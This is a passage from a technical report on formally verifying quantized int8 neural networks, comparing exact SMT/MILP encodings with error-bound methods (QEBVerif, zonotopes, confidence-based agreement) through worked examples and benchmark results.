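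Most of the improvement came from the interval analysis, which identifies the neurons that can clamp, and from the removal of dead branches. Without the interval analysis, the number of solved MNIST cases fell from 318 to 107, and without the branch removal it fell to 88. Leaving out the narrower bit-vectors or the reuse of multiplications reduced it by only 3 and 2 cases, respectively. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the latter two changes tie variables together in a way that hinders the quick guesses the solver tries first.

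Even with all three simplifications, the share of solved cases dropped from 100% to 56% as the radius grew from 1 to 4. Part of the difficulty may be inherent, since Henzinger and colleagues proved that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard (discussed in a later section).

### Writing rounding as inequalities

The alternative to bit-vectors is to treat the integers as numbers and use a MILP solver. Such solvers accept only linear constraints and have no operation for rounding or shifting. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to express rounding down with two inequalities. If v is the value before rounding and z is a whole number, they require

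v − c ≤ z ≤ v

for a constant c slightly below 1.

For example, shifting 55 right by two bits divides it by 4, which gives 13.75 before rounding. With c = 0.75, the inequalities become 13 ≤ z ≤ 13.75, and the only whole number in that range is 13. The constant must be less than 1, or a value that is already whole, such as 13, could also be rounded to 12. It must also be at least the largest fractional part that can occur, which is 1 − 2⁻ᶠ when the shift drops F bits.

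This second condition is essential for soundness. With c = 0.7, the range in the example would be 13.05 to 13.75, which contains no whole number, so the constraints would have no solution and the solver would report that no counterexample exists. A constant that is slightly too small can produce a false proof. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ for B-bit numbers, which is safe for every shift in their networks.

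Clamping needs a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and works as a switch. To express y = max(0, t), one can require that y is at least 0 and at least t, and add

y ≤ M · b and y ≤ t + M · (1 − b),

where M is a number larger than any value in the network. If b is 0, the first inequality forces y to be 0. If b is 1, the second forces y to equal t. The solver has to find out which setting is possible for each neuron, and the number of combinations doubles with every switch. Interval analysis helps here as well, because a neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of the limit needs no switch.

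MILP solvers do not offer wrap-around arithmetic, so Mistry and colleagues model an overflowing value as saturating, meaning that it stays at the largest or smallest number the format can hold. This matches the clamping step of an int8 layer but not an accumulator that wraps, so a MILP proof also has to establish that the accumulator never overflows, for example by using the width formula above.

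The MILP encoding solved all 800 cases on the networks and properties of Henzinger and colleagues within 180 seconds each, while the improved bit-vector encoding ran out of time on 288. On four other MNIST networks, the largest with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the MILP tool solved all 315 cases with eight threads, while an earlier bit-vector encoding solved none. The earlier encoding's running time also grew steeply with the number of bits. The MILP encoding's running time hardly changed, because a MILP solver stores every variable in the same 64-bit floating-point format. This is a considerable advantage at 8 bits, but floating-point arithmetic exposes the proof to the solver's own rounding errors.

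The MILP encoding did not outperform the earlier bit-vector encoding on every benchmark. On ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Mistry and colleagues checked four properties on each of 45 networks. The MILP tool timed out on 40 cases with one thread and 20 with eight, while the bit-vector encoding timed out on 5. Mistry and colleagues suspect that a single thread can get stuck in an unproductive part of the search.

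An exact encoding is also accurate only if it transcribes the arithmetic correctly. In their worked examples, Mistry and colleagues clamp signed 8-bit numbers to between −256 and 255, although their general formula gives the correct range, −128 to 127. The same error in a verification tool would produce a proof about a different network from the one the chip runs.

### Modeling production int8

The encodings above cover only the simplified layer, which has no zero-points and rescales by a power of two. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier tool that uses only integer variables, also supports only a simplified scheme.

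Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, modeled the default int8 scheme of PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning framework. Their tool, EQV, includes scales, zero-points and a separate weight scale for each output neuron. It encodes rounding to the nearest integer with the inequalities

v − 0.5 < z ≤ v + 0.5.

For 39/16, or 2.4375, the range runs from 1.9375 to 2.9375, and 2 is the only integer in it. For the tie at 2.5, the range excludes 2 and includes 3, so this encoding rounds ties up. A chip that rounds ties to the even neighbor would return 2, so verifying it would require different inequalities.

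EQV combines three methods. It uses interval-style analysis to bound every neuron, which may be enough to prove the property. It also searches for a counterexample by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most quickly weakens the correct answer. Rounding makes the network's output flat almost everywhere, which leaves no useful gradient to follow, so EQV builds a copy of the network that rounds its values but ignores rounding when it computes gradients. EQV then checks any counterexample on the integer network. If neither method settles the question, EQV gives the exact encoding to an integer-programming solver, along with the bounds it has already computed.

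EQV was much faster than the exact solver alone when input changes were small. For 100 MNIST images, a radius of 4 brightness steps and a limit of 300 seconds per image, the solver alone took 28,235 seconds on a small convolutional network and timed out on 94 images. EQV finished all 100 in 205 seconds. On a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, EQV cut the total time from 22,111 to 4,019 seconds and the timeouts from 67 to 10. EQV also far outperformed QVIP, but that comparison is rough because the two tools checked differently quantized networks.

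The table below shows EQV's results with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Each cell gives the percentages of images proved robust, shown to have a counterexample, and left undecided, in that order.

| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 neurons | 96; 2; 0 | 89; 9; 0 | 62; 28; 8 | 33; 57; 8 |
| 2 hidden layers of 256 | 90; 2; 8 | 41; 8; 51 | 6; 22; 72 | 1; 50; 49 |
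| 2 hidden layers of 512 | 88; 1; 11 | 16; 2; 82 | 1; 7; 92 | 0; 22; 78 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 90; 8; 0 | 64; 33; 1 | 31; 64; 3 | 11; 87; 0 |

The network with two layers of 512 neurons has about 670,000 parameters, almost thirteen times as many as the one Henzinger and colleagues verified. For this network, EQV settled 89% of images at radius 4, but only 18% at radius 8, which is about 3% of the brightness range. The hardest cases lie near the largest radius at which a network is still robust, because the bounds usually suffice at much smaller radii and the search soon finds a counterexample at much larger ones.

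More computing power made little difference. Running the interval analysis and the exact solver on 20 threads reduced the number of unsolved cases by less than 10%, and raising EQV's time limit from 5 to 30 minutes helped only slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that verifiers need parallel methods designed for neural networks. All of these networks classify small images of digits, while a driving network has to process far larger images.

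### Bounds on the integer network without exact solving

Exact solving is the most computationally demanding way to verify the integer network directly. A verifier can also compute sound bounds on g and stop if they prove the property. This method is incomplete, but its proofs still apply to the integer network.

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) defines interval analysis for integer layers. The method represents the range of each input by a center and a radius. The center of a neuron's sum is the weighted sum of the input centers, and its radius is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The method then rounds and clamps the two ends of the range. This is sound because neither operation can reverse the order of two numbers, so every value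 between the ends stays between them.

The nine inputs of the example network form a box with center (9, 6) and both radii equal to 1. The first hidden sum has center 39 and radius 5 + 1 = 6, so it ranges from 33 to 45, and from 2 to 3 after rounding. The second sum ranges from −15 to −3 and becomes 0. The output therefore lies between 2/16 and 3/16, or 0.125 and 0.1875. These are the values in the table at the start of this section. This method took one pass through the network instead of nine, and the work would be the same for a box with a billion inputs.

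Interval analysis gives looser bounds when two neurons depend on the same inputs in opposite ways. Over all 256 inputs, the first hidden value ranges from 0 to 5 and the second from 0 to 3. Interval analysis combines the two maxima, which gives an upper bound of (5 + 3 · 3)/16 = 0.875 on the output. The true maximum is 0.5625, because the first neuron reaches its maximum only when q₁ is large and the second only when q₁ is small. Interval analysis therefore cannot prove the limit of 0.6 that the step-by-step argument proved earlier.

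Zonotopes can often deal with this problem. A zonotope describes each quantity as a center plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, so it can represent two neurons' dependence on the same input. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) show how to pass a zonotope through rounding and clamping in a single step. They enclose the resulting staircase function between two parallel lines and prove that no narrower pair would contain it.

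Applied to all 256 inputs of the example network, their formulas give these upper lines for the two hidden values:

h₁ ≤ 0.920 · (s₁/16 + 0.9375) and h₂ ≤ 0.565 · (s₂/16 + 2.8125),

where s₁ = 5q₁ − q₂ and s₂ = 3q₂ − 3q₁ are the hidden sums. In the total h₁ + 3h₂, the two contributions of q₁ have opposite signs and almost cancel. The largest possible value is 9.53, reached at q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 15, so the output is at most 9.53/16 = 0.596. This proves the limit of 0.6 without a solver and without any case distinctions.

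Debbas and colleagues developed the method to bound the difference between g and f, which the next section discusses, but the part that analyzes the integer network also bounds g directly. On ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits, a complete pass through both networks took 0.002 seconds on average. A tighter version that adds linear constraints took 0.38 seconds.

Clamping helps these methods by keeping the interval for every hidden value in an int8 network between −128 and 127. In an ordinary ReLU network, intervals can keep growing from layer to layer. But Henzinger and colleagues point out that clamping also adds a second bend to the activation function, which makes a neuron harder to approximate with straight lines.

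A bounding method can also be made complete. An integer box contains finitely many inputs, so a verifier that keeps splitting an undecided box eventually reaches single inputs, where intervals are exact. With real inputs, the splitting might never end. Lechner and colleagues prove that their procedure always eventually returns a correct answer. It also runs entirely on a GPU, which SMT and MILP solvers cannot easily do. They make verification much easier by training the network to keep its intervals narrow. But the need for a proof then influences the network's design, and they report that such training becomes difficult at low precision.

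### Directions since 2025

In November 2026, Debbas and colleagues still described the exact SMT and integer-programming tools, including EQV, as computationally demanding and difficult to scale. Much of the recent work extends direct verification to other descriptions of the network, other properties and other kinds of network, rather than reducing the computation required.

One option is to verify the code that carries out the network's fixed-point arithmetic. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) did this with general software verifiers in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, and verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. They also replaced curved activation functions, which the MILP encoding of Mistry and colleagues cannot handle, with lookup tables. Lookup tables suit int8 particularly well because an 8-bit input has only 256 possible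 values, so a table with 256 entries can represent any function of it exactly.

*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) describes a similar process for graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects. The int8 weights, scales and zero-points are read from a saved PyTorch model and passed to ESBMC, a software verifier. The weight matrices must first be transposed because PyTorch swaps their rows and columns relative to the verifier's formula. The network had one layer with a hidden dimension of 5, so this shows that a saved int8 model can be passed to a verifier, but not that the method scales. Manino and colleagues, who work on floating-point code, expect software verifiers to need the specialized algorithms of neural network verifiers before they can handle larger networks.

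Knowing the exact stored integers also lets us state properties that have no meaning for f, such as whether the network's decision can change when a memory fault or an attacker flips a single bit of a stored weight. Flipping the highest bit of the 8-bit weight 85 turns it into −43. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool that proves that no such flip can change the decision on a given set of inputs, or identifies the weights where one could. It first computes bounds, then uses a MILP solver for the cases they leave open. They tested the tool on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits. However, they quantized only the weights and biases and assumed that the chip converts them back to floating point for the calculation, so the tool covers the stored integers exactly but not the integer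 arithmetic of an int8 chip.

A more radical approach is to choose a network that is easy to verify exactly. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks built from two-input logic gates, such as NAND and XOR, instead of multiplications. Training selects the gates, and the finished network is a circuit that can be translated without approximation into a true-or-false formula for a SAT solver. Kresse and colleagues proved properties that cover all pairs of similar inputs, not just small regions around test examples. One such property is that a confident prediction never depends on a person's gender.

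Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified tables with 7 to 16 columns. For two of the networks, each individual query took less than 10 seconds. A search for the lowest confidence level at which the property holds finished within eight hours for all networks except the larger ones trained on one of the five datasets.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) brings the idea closer to vehicles by analysing controllers that have an exact logic-circuit representation together with the physical system they control. When the analysis finds that the system could reach an unsafe state, the method changes only a small part of the circuit. Controllers of this type have learned demanding simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid robot move, about as well as conventional networks. They would be better suited to a new control function than to the job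 of an existing camera network, which a manufacturer would have to replace and retrain.

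## The case for proving the real-valued model and bounding the deviation

A manufacturer that wants to keep its existing network can take the error-bound approach, which leaves rounding out of the main proof. This approach appeals mainly because verifiers for real-valued networks are far more advanced than those for integer networks.

### What existing verifiers can do

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 properties in the main track of the field's annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time limits averaged less than two and a half minutes per property.

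The benchmarks included classifiers for German traffic signs, a simplified object detector and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The image classifier has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest network in the previous section's EQV tests, although some of the properties for this classifier allowed only one pixel to change.

The best tools enclose each ReLU between straight lines and adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds on the output. If the bounds still do not prove the property, the tool picks a neuron and treats its two cases separately. A ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so every split removes one source of error. Splitting helps less in an integer network, because an 8-bit neuron has up to 256 output levels and each half is still a step function.

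Engineers can use these tools for the error-bound route almost unchanged, because adding a margin only requires changing a number in the file that states the property. SuperSimple, a minimal program that the organizers entered as a baseline, settled 46% of the properties by searching for counterexamples and computing bounds without any splitting.

Mature verifiers can still give wrong answers. The organizers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The lead that real-valued verifiers have over integer verifiers may also shrink. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and it came second, settling 3,108 properties. PyRAT, which came third, already supports the floor function, which can be used to construct rounding.

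### The proof rule

The rule for an upper limit works the same way for a lower limit c. The two statements to prove are

f(x(q)) ≥ c + ε and |g(q) − f(x(q))| ≤ ε for every q in X.

By the second statement, g is never more than ε below f, so

g(q) ≥ f(x(q)) − ε ≥ (c + ε) − ε = c.

This holds however engineers obtain the two proofs, so they can use a different tool for each. The proof about f usually covers a box of real inputs, which is enough if the box contains x(q) for every q in X.

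A classifier needs twice the margin, because two of its outputs can move in opposite directions. Let fₖ be the score of the correct class k and fⱼ the score of some other class j. In the worst case, quantization lowers the first by ε and raises the second by ε:

gₖ − gⱼ ≥ (fₖ − ε) − (fⱼ + ε) = (fₖ − fⱼ) − 2ε.

The integer network is therefore certain to choose class k if fₖ leads every other score by more than 2ε. Suppose f gives a stop sign a score of 3.0 and its closest rival 2.2. With ε = 0.3, the lead of 0.8 exceeds 2ε = 0.6, so the classification is safe. With ε = 0.5, the scores could become 2.5 and 2.7, and the integer network would choose the wrong sign.

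The factor of 2 is necessary if we know only that each score can change by up to ε. But rounding errors in the earlier layers often shift both scores in the same direction. Engineers can use this by adding a last step to both networks that subtracts one score from the other, then bounding the deviation of that difference. The bound is at most 2ε and may be much smaller.

### What a single error bound costs

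As the previous section showed, one ε for all nine inputs around (9, 6) cannot prove that the example network's output is at least 0.12. With f's lowest output of 0.164 and the largest deviation of 0.067, the rule gives only

g ≥ 0.164 − 0.067 = 0.097.

This proves the output is at least 0.09. The rule falls short because it subtracts the largest deviation from the lowest output of f, and these occur at different inputs. At (8, 7), where f is lowest, the deviation is only 0.039.

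The value of 0.067 also assumes that the chip rounds up the tie at (9, 5). If it rounds down, the deviation at that input is 0.071 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.093, but the limit of 0.09 still holds.

Engineers can avoid some of the loss by bounding the deviation separately in each direction. On these nine inputs g is always below f, so an upper limit on g needs no margin. The highest output of f is 0.220, so g cannot exceed 0.220. A single ε of 0.067 for both directions would give a looser limit of 0.287.

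### How the deviation builds up from layer to layer

Differential analysis bounds the deviation of a larger network by following the difference between the real-valued and int8 versions through the layers. One could also compute each version's output range with existing tools and subtract one from the other, but this treats the two outputs as unrelated.

Consider one product in a weighted sum. The real-valued model multiplies a weight w by a value x, while the integer network multiplies slightly different numbers, which are w′ and x′ when converted to real units. The difference between the products is

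w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The first term is the error that the layer inherits from the previous one, multiplied by the weight. The second is the error in the weight itself. Adding these terms for all inputs of a neuron, and including the bias and the rounding, gives

deviation of the sum = inherited error + weight error + bias error ± half a rounding step.

The range of each part is easy to calculate. The weight and bias errors are known exactly, the range of x comes from an ordinary analysis of f, and the range of the inherited error was already calculated for the previous layer.

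Zhang and colleagues, who developed QEBVerif, work through this calculation for the example network with a larger input set. Each input may now differ by up to three steps from its value in (9, 6), so the first ranges from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. The calculation starts with an inherited error, because the integer layer divides its inputs by 16 instead of 15. This makes the first input too small by 0.025 to 0.050 and the second by 0.0125 to 0.0375.

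| Part of the deviation | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | −0.059 to −0.022 | −0.009 to 0.028 |
| Weight error | −0.010 to 0.030 | −0.070 to −0.030 |
| Bias error | 0 | 0 |
| Half a rounding step | −0.125 to 0.125 | −0.125 to 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 to 0.133 | −0.204 to 0.123 |

Next, the activation function leaves the first neuron's deviation unchanged, because that neuron is positive in both networks and stays below the upper clamp. The second neuron may be positive or negative. After the ReLU, its value in f is at most 0.2 and its value in g is at least 0, so g's value can be at most 0.2 below f's. Its deviation range narrows slightly, to between −0.2 and 0.123. QEBVerif has to distinguish 18 such combinations, because a neuron can be in three situations in f and six in g, which also has an upper clamp.

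The output layer repeats the calculation without rounding. Its weights are 0.25 and 0.75 in the integer network instead of 0.3 and 0.7, and the first hidden value in f lies between 0.36 and 0.92. The lower end is therefore

0.25 · (−0.194) + 0.75 · (−0.2) − 0.05 · 0.92 = −0.245,

and the upper end, calculated in the same way, is 0.118. The integer network's output is at most 0.245 below that of f and at most 0.118 above it.

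Checking all 49 inputs by hand shows that the deviation ranges from −0.152, at (6, 8), to 0.002, at (6, 9). The computed range is more than twice as wide because it is computed as if every error reached its worst value at once. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges would have given a much wider range still. With plain intervals, f lies between 0.108 and 0.416 and g between 0.0625 and 0.4375, so g − f could be anywhere from −0.354 to 0.330.

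The table also shows how much each source of error contributes to the bound. The first hidden neuron can be too low by 0.194, of which rounding contributes 0.125 and the weight error only 0.010. An engineer who needs a smaller bound should therefore give the hidden values more bits before adding bits to the weights. A later section works in the opposite direction, starting from the permitted deviation.

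### One proof for several deployments

A proof about the real-valued network f does not depend on the number format, so it applies to every version of the network whose deviation from f is within the margin. This matters to a manufacturer that runs the same trained network on different chips in different cars.

An 8-bit version of the example network can illustrate this. It stores weights and hidden values in units of 1/64 and divides the input range into 255 steps instead of 15. The first hidden neuron's weights become 77 and −13, the second's −45 and 51, and the output weights 19 and 45.

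The input set is the original small box, where each 4-bit input was within one step of (9, 6). It now contains 35 · 35 = 1,225 integer inputs instead of nine. The proof from earlier in this report that f is at least 0.164 covers all real inputs in the box, so it applies to the new inputs without any further work. Only the deviation has to be calculated again. Half a rounding step is now 1/128, or 0.008, and the recursion shows that g is at most 0.0055 below f. The 8-bit output is therefore at least

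0.164 − 0.0055 = 0.1585.

The 4-bit network violated the requirement that the output be at least 0.15, but the 8-bit network provably meets it. Both conclusions about the minimum output, 0.097 for 4 bits and 0.1585 for 8, rest on the same proof about f. A direct proof about the 4-bit network would not have helped verify the 8-bit one.

This saves the most work when the proof about f is hard and the deviation is easy to bound. The saving disappears if engineers retrain the weights for one of the chips. They could still compare the retrained network with the original f, but the deviation would then include every change from retraining, and the bound would probably be too large.

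### How far QEBVerif gets

Zhang and colleagues tested the differential analysis on a network from ACAS Xu. They used five inputs, each with five deviation limits ranging from 0.05 to 0.4, for a total of 25 tasks per radius. At the largest radius, 26, each normalized input can change by about 0.1. The table shows how many tasks the more precise version of the analysis proved.

| Bits | Radius 3 | Radius 6 | Radius 13 | Radius 19 | Radius 26 |
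|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

This symbolic version describes each neuron's lowest and highest values as formulas in the network's inputs rather than as a pair of numbers. When it subtracts the formulas for g and f, terms that appear in both cancel. At 8 bits it proved 24 of the 25 tasks at radius 3, in about a second each, but only 5 at radius 26. Those 5 may all belong to the same input.

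The unproved tasks may still be true. At 8 bits, the average width of the computed range grew from 0.01 at radius 3 to about 210 at radius 26, and a range that wide is almost certainly an overestimate. At 4 bits, the symbolic version adds a large rounding error at every layer, and these errors multiply on their way to the output. The simpler interval version from the worked example did better at 4 bits, proving 15 tasks at radius 3 and 9 at radius 6.

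On MNIST, the researchers tested five networks with 30 images, a radius of 3 and five limits per image. The last column shows the result of analysing the 8-bit and real-valued networks separately and subtracting their ranges.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits, ranges subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 79,500 | 88 | 130 | 136 | 64 |
| 2 of 100 | 89,600 | 49 | 88 | 108 | 0 |
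| 3 of 100 | 99,700 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 0 |
| 2 of 512 | 669,700 | 35 | 102 | 128 | 1 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 0 |

All figures are out of 150 tasks. Following the difference through the layers works better than subtracting the ranges, which proved almost nothing for networks with more than one hidden layer. Depth makes tasks harder to prove than width does. QEBVerif proved more tasks for the network with two layers of 512 neurons than for the one with three layers of 100, although the first has almost seven times as many parameters. For the largest network, the analysis took about four and a half minutes per task.

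These proofs bound the deviation but do not yet establish safety. The limits for MNIST were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so even the strictest would require the correct class to lead by more than 2. The tasks also covered only the predicted class's score, whereas the 2ε rule needs bounds on the other scores too. The researchers did not combine their bounds with proofs about f.

The fast analysis alone settled 60% of 2,700 tasks, a set that excluded the largest MNIST network and the two largest ACAS Xu radii. Adding QEBVerif's exact MILP stage, with up to an hour per task and 24 processor threads, raised this to 86%. Passing the ranges from the fast analysis to the solver as extra constraints settled another 79 tasks, bringing the total to 89%.

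The MILP stage weakens the case for this route, however, because it encodes g completely. Anyone with enough computing power to solve it could probably verify g directly, without giving up any margin. The argument that the error-bound route takes less computation therefore depends mainly on the fast analysis.

There is some evidence that the true deviation grows much more slowly than the bounds as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues used the full tool to narrow down the error of the smallest MNIST network at radii of 3, 5 and 7. The error hardly changed with 8 bits but increased significantly with 4. For 8-bit networks, better methods of calculating the bound may therefore tighten it considerably.

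### Zonotope bounds and the limits of separate analysis

Zonotopes are one candidate, and in November 2026 Debbas and colleagues published error bounds based on them. Their main contribution is the relaxation of rounding and clamping that the previous section used to bound g.

Treating rounding and clamping as two separate steps would add two new unknowns to the zonotope for each neuron and ignore how the steps fit together. The combined relaxation adds only one. If the value before rounding, v, stays inside the clamping range, the result lies between v − 1/2 and v + 1/2. If v can also fall far enough below zero for the lower clamp to matter, a flatter pair of lines gives a tighter fit. Let l be the lowest possible value of v and u′ the highest rounded result. The upper line then passes through the point where v = l and the result is 0, and through the left corner of the highest step, where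 v = u′ − 1/2. Its slope is

u′ / (u′ − l − 1/2).

The lower line has the same slope and touches or passes below the right-hand ends of the steps. Other formulas apply if the range crosses the upper clamp or both clamps.

A more precise version also constrains each result to lie between the lowest and highest steps the neuron can reach. These constraints turn the zonotope into a constrained zonotope, and a linear program then finds the smallest and largest deviations that satisfy them all.

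Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic analysis, without its MILP stage, on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the computed range of deviations around one input.

| Radius | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
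| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes give much tighter bounds than QEBVerif at radii 3 and 6, but QEBVerif gives tighter bounds from radius 13 on. Most of the advantage of constrained zonotopes at the small radii comes from the coarser formats. At radius 6, their bounds averaged 5.1 with 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but 3.7 with 10 bits, compared with 2.8 for QEBVerif.

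None of the three methods gives useful bounds at large radii. A range 435 wide fits within ±ε only if ε is more than 217. Even the best average in the table, 1.4, requires an ε of at least 0.7, more than the largest limit Zhang and colleagues set for this benchmark. Individual networks may have good bounds despite these averages, but the averages suggest that the bounds are practical only for small input sets.

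At radius 19, the zonotope bounds on quantization error varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, even though a 10-bit network's steps are one sixteenth the size of a 6-bit network's. The bounds barely changed because Debbas and colleagues send a separate zonotope through each network and subtract the results at the end.

A very simple case shows the effect. Let f(x) = x, and let g round x to the nearest multiple of a step s. The true deviation is at most s/2 in either direction, so its range has a width of s. If x lies between −R and R, a separate analysis finds that f lies between −R and R, and that g lies between −R − s/2 and R + s/2. Subtracting the two ranges gives a total width of

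4R + s.

For R = 10, the computed range of deviations is 40.25 wide with steps of 1/4 and 40.02 wide with steps of 1/64. The finer steps make the true range 16 times narrower but shrink the computed range by less than 1%, because almost all of the computed width comes from the size of the input set, which both networks share and which does not depend on quantization.

In this simple case, using the same unknown for x in both networks would solve the problem because it would cancel in the subtraction. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input unknowns on the ACAS Xu networks, and the average width barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. Most of the width probably comes from the unknowns that the relaxed activations add in each network, which cannot cancel because they are separate for f and g. A larger input set produces more of these unknowns because more neurons can be either positive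 or negative. At radius 19, QEBVerif's symbolic bounds still improved as the number of bits increased.

### Equal classifications above a confidence level

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines zonotopes with differential analysis. Its tool, VeryDiff, sends three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. On a set of MNIST tasks, VeryDiff proved 352 bounds on the deviation, while α,β-CROWN proved 175 when applied to the two networks joined into one. However, VeryDiff compares two real-valued networks, one made by pruning connections or neurons from the other. It does not model rounding, so it cannot yet bound the deviation of an int8 network.

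Their analysis of classifiers also applies to quantization. The claim that two networks always choose the same class over a large set of inputs is usually false, because any such set contains inputs where f's two highest scores are equal, and even a tiny deviation can then change the winner. Where the claim is true, a bound on the difference does not help to prove it, since f's lead may be smaller than the bound. In the experiments, tracking the difference slowed the proofs.

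Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. A classifier usually converts its scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of each score by the sum of these powers for all classes. If class i has a confidence of at least δ, then for every other class j

e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ) ≥ δ,

because leaving the remaining classes out of the sum can only make the fraction larger. Rearranging gives

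zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

A confidence of 90% thus guarantees a lead of at least 2.2, and 99% guarantees a lead of at least 4.6. Together with the 2ε rule, this turns an error bound into a statement about confidence. The two networks must agree whenever f's confidence is above

1 / (1 + e^(−2ε)).

The confidence threshold is 73% for ε = 0.5, 88% for ε = 1, and 98% for ε = 2. The strictest limit in QEBVerif's MNIST tests was 1. If that limit held for all ten scores, the integer network would provably agree with f on every input in the set that f classifies with more than 88% confidence.

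The rule also works in reverse. If g's highest score leads by more than 2ε, f must give the same class. This is useful because the vehicle's chip computes g, not f, so the vehicle could check the lead while driving and treat any result with a smaller lead with caution.

VeryDiff proved 77 of these confidence-based statements for pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. Some of the guarantees were very weak. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 99.99999%.

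The error-bound route also needs a proof that f is correct and confident enough throughout the input set, because the agreement proof only shows that g gives the same answer as f. If f is 99% confident that a stop sign is a speed limit sign, the agreement proof ensures that g misclassifies it in the same way.

### Bounds that hold for most inputs

Another way to get smaller bounds is to allow exceptions. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) require the deviation to stay within ε for at least a share γ of the inputs, measured by volume. They argue that engineers should not have to reject an efficient network because of a single rare input.

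The method first bounds the deviation above and below by linear functions of the input, then uses a statistical inequality to estimate how often the deviation stays within the limit. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values, while SimCert uses Bernstein's, which also depends on their variance. Including the variance helps because most quantization errors are close to the average.

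In the researchers' example, with one input spread evenly between −1 and 1, the older inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within the limit, and the new one raises this to 23.6%. Both guarantees are very cautious. The linear bounds are 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the limit is 0.5 in either direction. The upper bound never exceeds 0.5, and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.56, so at least 77.8% of inputs are safe.

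Li and colleagues report larger certified input sets than earlier methods on ACAS Xu and image classifiers. But this kind of result cannot replace ε in the proof rule, which requires the bound to hold for every input in X. The share γ also refers to inputs drawn evenly from a box, and images from a car's camera are not spread evenly. A region covering 1% of the box could contain most of the images the car records in fog.

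## Fixing the permitted deviation first

The error-bound route can also start from the safety proof instead of the converted network. Engineers first work out how much deviation, δ, the proof tolerates. They then choose number formats that keep the implementation within that limit, so that ε ≤ δ.

In the example network, the output of f never falls below 0.164 on the small box around (9, 6). If the vehicle needs an output of at least 0.15, g may fall at most 0.014 below f, so δ = 0.014. The layer-by-layer calculation from the previous section can now test formats one at a time. With 5 bits, which store weights and hidden values in eighths, g could be up to 0.057 below f, about four times δ. The 5-bit network does violate the requirement, because its output is 0.125 at the integer input (17, 14), which lies in the box. With 6 bits, which store the values in sixteenths, the bound is 0.008,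 so 6 bits are enough.

Not every number in the network needs 6 bits. Rounding the hidden neurons' weights to quarters again, with everything else unchanged, lowers the bound slightly to 0.006, because the coarser weights happen to push the output up. The bound is still well within δ. Choosing a separate width for each part of a network is called mixed-precision tuning.

### Why this order suits controllers

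A controller's output changes the car's motion, which determines the controller's next input. If the car brakes slightly too gently, it will be going slightly too fast and be slightly too close at the next decision. These small errors can add up over thousands of decisions, so a bound on the deviation of one output does not prove that the car avoids a collision. Checking that each state is safe by itself is not enough either. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* points out that a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast for braking to prevent a later collision.

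A closed-loop proof covers the network and the physics together. If it shows that the car stays safe even when every command is off by up to δ, engineers no longer have to track how rounding errors build up over time. They only have to keep each command within δ of the one f would give, which they can check on the network alone.

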